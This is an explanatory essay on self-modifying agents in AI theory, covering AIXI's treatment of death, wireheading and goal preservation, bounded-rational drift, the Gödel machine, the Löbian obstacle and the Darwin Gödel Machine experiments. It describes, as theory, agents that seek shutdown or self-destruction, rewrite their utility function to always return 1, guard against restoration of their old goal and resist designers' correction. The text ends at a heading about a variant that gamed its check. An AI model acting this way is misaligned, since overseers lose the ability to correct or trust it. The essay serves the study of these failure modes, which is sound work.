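If some of the programs on AIXI's list may never print another percept, its probabilities for all the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Suppose they add up to 0.9. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. AIXI chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept comes, it takes no further action.

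An agent of this kind provably behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Its designers don't have to specify that zero, because a future with no percepts adds nothing to the sum of rewards.

So AIXI does have hypotheses in which its experience stops when the anvil lands, and Yudkowsky's claim that it cannot conceive of such an effect is too broad. These hypotheses describe a world that stops sending AIXI input, but that world doesn't contain the computer AIXI runs on. A comment under *The Problem with AIXI* describes a halting program as a prediction that everything ends, rather than a prediction of a world without AIXI. An agent that cared about the world after its death would need to distinguish the two, but AIXI counts only its own rewards, so it assigns no value to either.

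Rob B argues that such a hypothesis gets less weight, because a program with a special rule for stopping is always longer than some program that fits the same past and carries on. If the rule takes ten extra bits, the program gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight, and no percept before the anvil falls can favour it. But the rule may add fewer bits if it also explains other things. One reader of the dialogue proposes wiring several AIXItl machines together, so that each receives the others' observations and rewards, and then dropping an anvil on one of them. A program that treats all the machines alike might be shorter than one that makes an exception for the machine doing the predicting. AIXI could plausibly learn about anvils this way without being hit by one, though nobody has shown that the program treating the machines alike would outweigh the other.

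Death is always worth 0, so how attractive it is depends on where the other rewards lie relative to 0. For example, an agent with ten steps left might have three options. A safe routine gives a reward of 0.3 per step. A gamble kills the agent immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives 0.9 per step. The third option is certain death. The middle column shows the expected total for each option, and the last column shows the totals after the designers subtract 1 from every reward.

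| Option | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe routine | 3 | −7 |
| Gamble | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Certain death | 0 | 0 |

Certain death is the worst option when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change the ranking of options, since every option loses equally, but here the subtraction doesn't apply to the steps after death. If the designers add an explicit death state that gives a reward of −1 per step, the totals become −7, −5.5 and −10, which restores the original ranking. The robot in the previous section that lost a point for each lost game had the same reason to prefer being switched off.

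Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a nonzero value, the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Neither theorem implies that the agent keeps its risk low. It avoids death only to the extent that dying would reduce its expected reward, and in the middle column of the table it accepts an even chance of dying because the gamble has a higher expected reward.

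"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. The paper also acknowledges that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to shut itself down would be a considerable design problem.

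AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and surviving can make it underestimate the danger. Suppose it considers two environments that are identical except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at each step and the other never does. It is in the dangerous one and starts out 99 per cent sure of that, so it puts its risk of dying at the next step at 9.9 per cent. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 44 steps, AIXI thinks the two are about equally likely and puts the risk at 4.9 per cent. Only about one such agent in 38,000 survives 100 steps, and by then it puts the risk below 0.03 per cent, although the true risk is still 10 per cent.

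Only AIXI's death could be evidence for the dangerous environment, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk along the path it takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk is. The estimate falls faster when the danger is greater: if the dangerous environment killed half of all agents at each step, AIXI would think the safe one more likely after seven steps. If the machine from the worked example learned in this way and was first offered the shield after 51 steps, it would decline, even though the shield would still raise its true expected output by about two units.

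The result does not cover actions that AIXI never takes. If AIXI believes from the start that jumping off a cliff is fatal, it never jumps, and nothing it experiences weakens that belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes the broader point that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of other actions. Likewise, an AIXI that starts out wary enough of anvils will stay wary, but if it is not wary enough, its own experience cannot correct it before an anvil hits it.

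### Two attempts to put the agent into its predictions

In 2025 two groups changed AIXI so that it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, presents the most direct change, joint AIXI. Its list contains programs that print the whole history, both actions and percepts. To judge an action, joint AIXI assumes that the action comes next in the history and predicts the percepts that would follow. A program gains weight if it predicted what the agent did, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world.

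Wyeth and Hutter test these predictions in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it. AIXI's original predictor learns this rule, but they prove that for some sequences of actions the joint predictor never becomes permanently confident of it. No program can generate such a sequence, so an adversary would have to choose it. They consider this worst case because no program on joint AIXI's list can compute joint AIXI's own actions either, so the usual learning guarantees do not apply. Joint AIXI might never produce one of these sequences when it chooses its own actions, and whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments remains an open question.

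They also show that if the joint predictor's probabilities are rescaled so that they always add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is also an open question. But rescaling removes the missing probability, which was the only part of the predictions that could stand for death.

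*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, addresses the mismatch that makes joint AIXI hard to analyse. The agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions together with everything else. For learning to work, the agent's list of hypotheses has to include the true universe, with the agent in it. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this by giving the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what other programs will print, even programs that consult the same oracle. With one kind of oracle, they prove that universes containing these agents are on the agents' list, so the agents' predictions converge to the truth. With a second kind, which they invented, the proof covers agents that only approximate the best plan, such as agents that look further ahead and allow less error as time goes on.

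The main benefit they describe is in dealing with other agents. If two copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate, each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's and expect that if it cooperates, the other will too. They also prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead will, in some environments and for some ways of measuring simplicity, never settle on the best response to its own beliefs. This result applies to Self-AIXI, an earlier variant that predicts its own policy separately from the environment and plans one step at a time.

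Meulemans and colleagues assign the missing probability to a separate symbol, which means that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. Their agents can therefore represent a complete end, much as AIXI can in Martin and colleagues' interpretation. A model of the universe could also predict that the agent will choose badly after a blow to the head. Whether this prediction affects the agent's decision depends on how the agent plans.

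Suppose an agent has ten steps left and earns 1 per step when it chooses well and 0.5 when it chooses at random. Someone offers it a bonus of 2 to accept a blow that would make all its later choices random, and its self-model predicts this effect correctly. An agent that plans all the way to its horizon assumes it will always take the best available action, whatever its self-model predicts. It therefore expects 12 with the blow and 10 without it, and accepts, though it will get only 7. An agent that plans one step ahead uses its self-model for the later steps, so it compares 7 with 10 and refuses. The agent that accounts for its own impairment is therefore one that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and such agents can fail to reach the best response. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers AIXI-like agents whose code the environment can read and write,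 which exposes them directly to this kind of damage.

Neither attempt represents limited computation. Joint AIXI still assumes that it can finish an impossible calculation at every step. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the serious limitation of an earlier oracle-based AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement. Meulemans and colleagues prove, for their own kind of oracle, that an approximate agent can choose each action by asking a limited number of questions. But the agent's predictions ignore that limit, and it never estimates how much more reward it could get by asking more questions. An agent would have reason to buy a second processor only if it made some such estimate, as Hibbard's agent does by learning a model of its own performance.

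## Agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals

AIXI's actions can affect everything in its model of the world, but AIXI itself is not in that model. A real robot may be able to reach its own computer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The robot changes itself on purpose and the rover by accident, but both will choose later actions differently as a result.

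Everitt and colleagues, like Hibbard before them, model this by splitting each action into two parts. One part does something in the world, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action. A chess robot's action at move 5 might be "advance the pawn, then use policy B". Policy B then chooses move 6, along with a policy for move 7. An agent that selects its present policy every time never modifies itself. In another version of the model, the agent instead selects its next utility function, and its next policy is whichever is best according to that function.

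Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a policy is a rule for responding to the agent's whole history. A game-playing program that loses with an opening and then avoids it may have followed the same rule throughout. It modifies itself only when it replaces that rule with another.

The model assumes that agents can make any change to themselves at any step, without penalty. This deliberately overstates what agents can do. If an agent does itself no harm when it could change anything, the same result covers agents with fewer options. The model also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend directly on the changes it makes, so a new policy matters only through the actions it leads to.

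### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard adapts his pair of equations to this setting and keeps their symbols, but the value v now also depends on the policy π that is in charge:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′), where a′ and π′ are the action and next policy that π selects after h

v(π, ha) = the sum over all observations o of ρ(o | ha) × v(π, hao)

After every history, the best agent, π\*, selects the action and next policy with the largest value. Unlike in the original equations, this value depends on the later actions that the next policy would actually choose, so changing to a worse policy lowers it.

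By Proposition 8.1, an agent following π\* never chooses to change it. The result depends on three assumptions: the environment interacts with the agent only through observations and actions, the agent has enough computing power to calculate these values, and it changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that after some history h, π\* takes action a′ and replaces itself with a different policy, π′. Since it changes only for a strict improvement, π′ must be worth more than π\* after that same action: v(π′, ha′) > v(π\*, ha′).
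2. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities. For one average to be larger, there must be at least one observation o after which π′ is worth more than π\*.
3. At that point the two policies share the same history, so they have the same utility so far and the same discount factor. The difference must come from what they select next, which means that π′ selects a more valuable combination of action and next policy than π\* does.
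4. But π\* selects the most valuable combination after every history, by definition. So no such π′ exists.

Proposition 8.1 assumes that the agent's policy cannot be improved, so it rules out self-improvement as well as changes of goal. The agent is like a driver who has a sheet listing the fastest onward road from every junction. A sheet with different roads would slow her down unless those roads were equally fast. Omohundro's chess robot could gain by rewriting its program only because its play had room for improvement. Hibbard uses the proposition as a baseline before he turns to agents with limited resources.

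The proposition also leaves out improvements to the environment model. Suppose an agent's model gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, and a rival model gives 60 per cent. If the agent uses its own model to judge the rival, it will conclude that carrying an umbrella because of the rival's forecast is usually a waste of effort. It can discover that the rival is better only by comparing both models with the weather it has already seen. Hibbard therefore makes model revision part of the agent's definition, rather than an action the agent chooses to raise its utility.

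### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues ask what happens if designers overlook self-modification when they specify how an agent values the future. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

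If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent earns an average of 0.7 a step by playing well, its discounted total is 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7. If it switches to the new function, every move is equally good, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.2 a step by the old function, or 2 in total. By the new function, it earns 1 a step, or 10 in total. All these totals start from the first step when the new function would be in force. Whether the agent types the command depends on which of these numbers it compares.

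| Agent | Whose utility function it uses | Who it predicts will choose its later actions | Value of switching | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later step | Its present or its changed policy | 10 | 7 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its changed policy | 2 | 7 |

The hedonistic agent switches to a utility function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that always selecting this function is an optimal policy for any such agent. The policy's value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible because utility never exceeds 1 per step. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts that it will act badly after the switch, because it will judge those actions by the new function.

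After the switch, the agent may care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring the old function, or it may not care whether it survives. Everitt and colleagues leave open which will happen, but it depends partly on how the new function treats shutdown. If shutdown ends the sum of utilities, as death does for AIXI, staying on is worth 10 and being switched off is worth 0, so the agent has a strong reason to protect itself. If the function also returns 1 for every step after shutdown, both are worth 10, so it has no such reason.

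An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but predicts that its present policy will choose every later action, even after it has replaced that policy. The theorem for this agent shows that it gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which self-modification they make at some step. The agent is therefore indifferent between self-modifications, and may damage itself because it has no reason not to. If our chess player tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to type the command, and could never undo it, its true expected utility would be about 2.5 instead of 7.

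Cartesian agents are typically ignorant in this sense. A good self-model is not enough to prevent this ignorance, because the agent also has to use the model when it plans. The agent in the previous section that accepted a blow to the head had a correct self-model but did not use it in planning.

The realistic agent compares 2 with 7 and leaves its utility function alone. The theorem assumes that the agent's original policy is optimal for its original utility function. Every later policy it adopts will then choose actions worth exactly as much, by that original function, as the ones the original policy would have chosen. Everitt and colleagues prove this one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal but selects a successor that would act worse after some possible percept. Taking the same action in the world and selecting the original policy instead would have had a higher value,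 which contradicts the assumption that the current policy is optimal.

Hibbard's equations also describe a realistic agent, but his proposition depends on a rule that the agent modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. Without that rule, the proposition shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself, and others might. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and cover every optimal policy. Their agent may still modify itself, for example by installing a faster program that makes the same moves, but it cannot lose anything by doing so.

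They also observe that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never expects a change of policy to be a strict improvement, so under his rule it keeps its current policy. This protection works only when the agent can separate a self-modification from its other actions, as it can in both models. The rover cannot take the short route without hitting the rock. If it ignores damage to its computer and the short route saves time, the route looks like a strict improvement, and the rule allows the rover to take it.

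The result that the realistic agent keeps its goal depends partly on the assumption that its utility and observations don't depend directly on its self-modifications. This assumption excludes all three of Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function that refers to itself makes utility depend on the modification. If other agents can see that the agent has a preference for revenge, they behave differently, which changes what the agent observes. Deleting part of a function to save memory has no benefit when using memory has no downside. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Omohundro on these cases.

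The theorem also covers only the actions the agent actually takes, so a realistic agent might adopt a policy that would play terribly from positions it never intends to reach. It concerns changes to the utility function, not to the evidence that function receives, so the chess agent could still interfere with the program that reports who won.

Keeping the original utility function is good only if the designers got it right. If they made a mistake, a realistic agent resists correction. It may also delete a rule that makes it try random actions, because these usually lower its expected utility. Without them, though, it may never discover that its model of the world is wrong.

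Learning what people want can cause the same problem. Suppose an assistant starts with the utility function "cups of tea served", and its designers include a rule that changes this to coffee if its owner asks for coffee. The rule can only reduce the amount of tea served, which is all the current function values, so a realistic assistant removes it. Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent instead average over a pool of possible utility functions, weighting each by its probability given the agent's history. Hibbard points out that this average is itself a single utility function that never changes. Such an assistant can learn that its owner prefers coffee without modifying its goal, so it has no need to remove the rule. It may still have reason to influence what its owner says if tea is easier to make.

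Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's goal preservation requires an agent to anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and to judge the future by its present utility function. Hibbard's condition for self-protection parallels the first requirement, but the agent must anticipate the consequences of damage instead of self-modification. An agent can know everything about itself and still fail the second requirement, as the hedonistic agent does. Both theorems also assume that the agent knows from the start which actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues name learning this from experience as the next problem.

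### When the agent calculates imperfectly

No real agent finds the best action every time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that even a nearly perfect agent can be far from safe from harmful self-modification.

They study ε-optimisers, agents whose chosen action may be worth less than the best one available, but by at most a small amount ε. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the most total discounted utility an agent can expect is 10. If ε is 0.1, the agent gives up at most 1 per cent of that.

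Now suppose that at step 1 the agent considers a policy that works perfectly for 44 steps and earns no utility from step 45 onwards. The lost utility is worth 10 when valued at step 45, but at step 1 the agent discounts it to 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097. That is less than 0.1, so adopting this policy is within the agent's permitted error.

If the agent could not modify itself, it would choose again at step 45. Avoiding the collapse would then be worth 10, a hundred times the agent's permitted error, so the agent would avoid it. An agent that has adopted the new policy will not reconsider at step 45, because it no longer has the policy that would have made that choice.

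Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

and they construct cases that come within a factor of γ of this limit. In our example, the limit is 0.26 at step 10, 0.74 at step 20 and 2.1 at step 30, and it reaches the full 10 at step 45. Agents that discount more heavily can deteriorate sooner. If the permitted error is again 1 per cent of the maximum, total loss becomes possible by step 22 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only by step 460 with 0.99. Setting ε to zero gives a loss of zero at every step, which recovers the result for the realistic agent.

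This limit applies to the average over all possible outcomes, so an unlucky agent can do worse much sooner. One of the paper's examples, which seems to have two labels swapped in print, shows how. Suppose an unusual percept has a 1 per cent chance of appearing at the first step. The agent adopts a policy that behaves perfectly after the usual percept but earns nothing from the second step onwards if the unusual one appears. The loss in that case would be 9, but the agent multiplies it by the 0.01 probability and gets 0.09, which is again within its permitted error of 0.1.

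Tětek and colleagues consider agents that calculate perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, environment model or discount factor. Such an agent can lose utility, but the possible loss does not grow with time. Because it always takes the action it believes is best, it never adopts a policy it believes is worse.

A loss that stays constant can still be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the agent misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If the probabilities in its environment model are wrong by up to one percentage point, the upper limit is about 1.65. A small prediction error could therefore make this agent lose far more than the ε-optimiser loses in its first 20 steps, although the ε-optimiser can eventually lose everything.

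These are worst cases. An ε-optimiser has no reason to prefer the policy that collapses at step 45, but it also lacks sufficient reason to reject it, much as the ignorant agent has no reason to reject damage. How often such agents would choose badly depends on how many of the nearly best policies end in disaster, which the theorem doesn't establish. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic kinds of error would have a similar effect over long periods, but say that this needs checking. They also assume that no operator ever steps in to correct the agent.

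Measured at the start, the loss is at most ε, so the agent has not failed by the standards it held then. That is acceptable to someone who really cares that little about step 45. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they will still care about step 45 when it arrives.

The agents in this model have no explicit knowledge of their errors. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that could reason about its errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that this reasoning might contain errors of the same size. If the agent had a reliable estimate of its errors, it could refuse any change whose predicted gain was smaller than the likely mistake. This would stop it from drifting into the bad policy by accident, but it could still choose such a policy deliberately. Because the agent discounts the future, a policy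 that gained 0.2 in the first few steps and collapsed at step 45 would still be a real improvement by its own standard.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

All these results concern agents that maximise a sum of utilities. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object more generally in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, denying that a rational agent must preserve its goals to achieve them.

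Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends you have, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are supposed to apply whatever an agent's final goals are, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it has not yet failed before it abandons the goal, and the goal is no longer its own afterwards.

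Southan also defended the argument on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion with the same title, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One critic there adapts an example from the article. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. Southan and colleagues find no time at which she is irrational, because she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second.

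The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they call the delay objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure that she will later lack something she needs, such as paint. They make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself, because she can then fail only after she has stopped having the goal. The critic answers that means-rationality depends on whether she takes the necessary means, not on whether she actually fails. This seems right, because if Marian threw away her paint and died in the night, she would never fail at a goal she still had, but throwing away the paint would still have been a poor way to get a blue wall.

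A more direct reply applies to the utility maximisers in this section. Such an agent's present utility function assigns a number to every later history, including those in which the agent wants something else. The agent can therefore calculate the value of abandoning a goal, as it can for any other action. In the chess example, abandoning the goal has a value of 2, compared with 7 for keeping it.

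Several readers on the forum make this point. One contrasts an agent that uses its present values to add up the worth of all later states with an agent that judges each state by the values it will have at the time. Another suggests that the article really describes the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. Southan disagrees, because a hedonistic agent changes its goal to get more satisfaction, whereas he claims only that "goal abandonment does not dissatisfy anything." He argues that dropping a goal is not irrational, but he doesn't predict that agents will do it, and he agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

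Southan gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A reader would count one failure if she gives up the goal and none if she keeps it. By that count, she should keep it on Monday. Southan counts no failures in either case, because turning down the cake isn't a failure once she no longer has the goal.

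This way of counting is hard to distinguish from the hedonistic agent's. If our chess agent keeps its goal, it expects to earn 7 out of a possible 10, a shortfall of 3. Abandoning the goal would leave it with no shortfall on any goal it still holds. An agent that tried to minimise such shortfalls would therefore abandon every goal it expected to miss even slightly. Southan can answer that he is describing what rationality permits, not what agents try to minimise. But then we can't use his argument to predict what any particular agent will do, and it doesn't affect the theorem about realistic agents.

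Some readers think Southan's argument works only for extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each make ten paperclips, and one of them also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that counts only the next step is indifferent between them, but one that counts the paperclips it will make over its whole life keeps its goal. One reader argues that planning two steps ahead is usually enough for the agent to keep its goal, except when the new goal would lead to the same actions as the old one. Southan replies that short-sightedness is irrelevant to his argument, and that critics should look at what it means to have a goal.

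This is also where the argument is strongest. Some agents judge the future by present utility, but an agent can have a goal and take sensible means to it without doing so. One reader accepts this but still expects people to build AI systems that judge the future this way, because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible but replies that it relies on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom would want, since they meant their conclusion to cover even a superintelligence quite unlike people or present-day AI.

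## The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

An ideal agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but an agent with a poor program can gain a lot from doing so if it can tell good rewrites from bad ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. Twenty-two years later, another group built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which makes the change first and then measures the result.

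### Rewriting by proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer running a program with two parts. One part deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The search starts from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as true. They describe:

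- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- the complete initial program, including the proof searcher
- what each computation and each action costs
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the utility function, for example the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

A program can hold a description of itself without circularity, because some programs can print their own text.

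The searcher produces candidate replacement programs and attempted proofs. It looks for a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time gives higher utility than keeping the present program. If it proves such a theorem early enough, the machine switches. The new program may overwrite almost everything, including the searcher. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, so it doesn't need to calculate either one exactly. For instance, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment needed to install the faster version.

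Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the new program is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. The search continues as long as the present program runs, so the utility of continuing already includes the value of any rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting were worth more, the target theorem would be false.

Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 per step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 1.5 per step, for a total of 150, but would delete the searcher. Suppose its axioms also imply that 40 more steps of searching would produce a program that earns 2 per step. Waiting is worth 40 + 120 = 160, so the machine doesn't switch. A version of the rewrite that kept the searcher running at the same speed would be worth 60 + 120 = 180, and the machine would switch to that.

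"Optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. Schmidhuber requires the axioms to be consistent, but they also need to be true, since consistent axioms that describe the hardware incorrectly could justify a harmful rewrite. The theorem also doesn't imply that the machine ever improves. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine will also run out of time or memory. The machine ignores any improvement it can't prove to be one, so it could run its first program for ever.

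The Gödel machine can also rewrite its utility function, but it evaluates the change with its current function, as the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues does.

### Does the machine represent damage and growth?

The Gödel machine represents its own program and the resources needed to run it. Hibbard says that it represents neither the vulnerability of its computer and program to the environment nor the possible growth of its computing resources. He cites a later account, Schmidhuber (2009), but the 2006 revision of the original paper only partly supports this claim.

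The construction that Schmidhuber works out in detail fits Hibbard's description. A fixed rule determines how the hardware moves from one state to the next. The environment supplies data to a particular area of memory, and only when the program requests it. In this construction, a falling anvil can't change the program, and the fixed rule can't speed up.

Schmidhuber also points out in the same paper that suitable actions may postpone the end of the machine's life. The utility function adds up reward until that end, which need not be known in advance. One of his examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and dies if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff. The robot's reward is proportional to its lifetime, so survival is close to being its goal, which makes staying alive a weak example of an instrumental action.

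Schmidhuber gives a better example for resources. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend the first ten years building faster hardware. If it earned no reward during those years and its reward afterwards was proportional to its speed, this would increase its total reward if the new hardware was more than about 11 per cent faster. The calculation is the same as for the second processor in the worked example. Schmidhuber also says that all physical hardware makes errors, and that a realistic Gödel machine should assign probabilities to what its own hardware will do.

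So Hibbard is right about the detailed construction, but his claim is too broad for the general design, which can account for both damage and growth if the designers write them into the axioms. His condition still holds, because a machine whose axioms rule out hardware failure can't prove that a shield is worth the resources it requires.

### Trusting a successor

A machine that replaces its proof searcher leaves its later decisions to a different reasoner. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this situation in 2013, in work announced in the forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agents have a goal instead of a utility function and take an action only if they can prove that it achieves the goal. One possible action is to build a successor that works the same way.

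To approve the successor, the agent has to trust proofs that nobody has written yet. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that this is harder than approving a single action because the agent must affirm that every judgement the successor might make is correct.

The "Löbian obstacle" stands in the way. It follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarises the theorem, a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent and its proofs would be worthless. A successor with the same axioms would raise the same problem, so a consistent agent can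 vouch only for one with weaker axioms. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before.

The obstacle limits which proofs the machine can find, but it doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns what follows once the machine has a proof. The obstacle probably matters little for a rewrite that makes a routine faster without changing its output, and a great deal for one whose value depends on the new searcher being right.

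Hibbard answers that agents don't need the kind of logic in which the obstacle arises. Löb's theorem applies to theories that include ordinary arithmetic, which has infinitely many numbers. Our universe, he estimates, can hold at most 10^124 bits of information over the next trillion years. In a finite world, "every state of the successor is safe" is shorthand for a very long list of statements (state 1 is safe, state 2 is safe, and so on), and anyone with enough time could settle it by checking each one. A theory of such a world is consistent, and every statement in it is either provable or refutable. Hibbard reports that he could find no counterpart of Gödel's theorems for finite worlds.

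A successor with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, too many to list and check one by one. The agent would have to look for a shorter proof, and Hibbard accepts that it might not find one. He has replaced a theoretical obstacle with a practical one, which may be just as serious for any agent that someone could build.

Other papers keep infinite arithmetic and change the logic or the level of trust required. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than full certification.

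Hibbard also doubts that proof is worth the effort. A proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is reliable, so he considers it no more dependable than a statistical estimate. On that view, the obvious alternative is to try the rewrite and see whether it works.

### Rewriting by trial

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool may improve a program's work on one project but worsen it on another.

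Their system breeds coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The language model stays the same throughout. What changes is the Python program around it, which contains its tools, its instructions and its way of working. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The loop then goes as follows:

1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
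2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and writes a request for one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

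The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. The formula for an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working offspring is:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no offspring gets 0.12, so the outer program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Weaker agents therefore get a chance to produce better descendants. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark include two that scored worse than their own parents.

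Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
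| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark the improvement was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both self-editing and the archive are essential. The evidence for the archive is stronger, because the system made almost no progress without it. Without self-editing, the system still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. An unchanging editor plus selection therefore produced most of the improvement, and letting improved agents do the editing added the rest.

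The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as a tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file, or a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. Some of them also helped other language models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, scoring 36.8 per cent with the same model, compared with 35.6 per cent for the first agent.

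Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still do basic code editing, so almost half the self-modifications broke the ability needed to make the next one. Omohundro expected a self-modifying system to study itself carefully because mistakes could be disastrous. Here a mistake ruined only one copy, which the outer program discarded, so the system as a whole could survive the damage without any agent predicting it.

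### A variant that gamed its check

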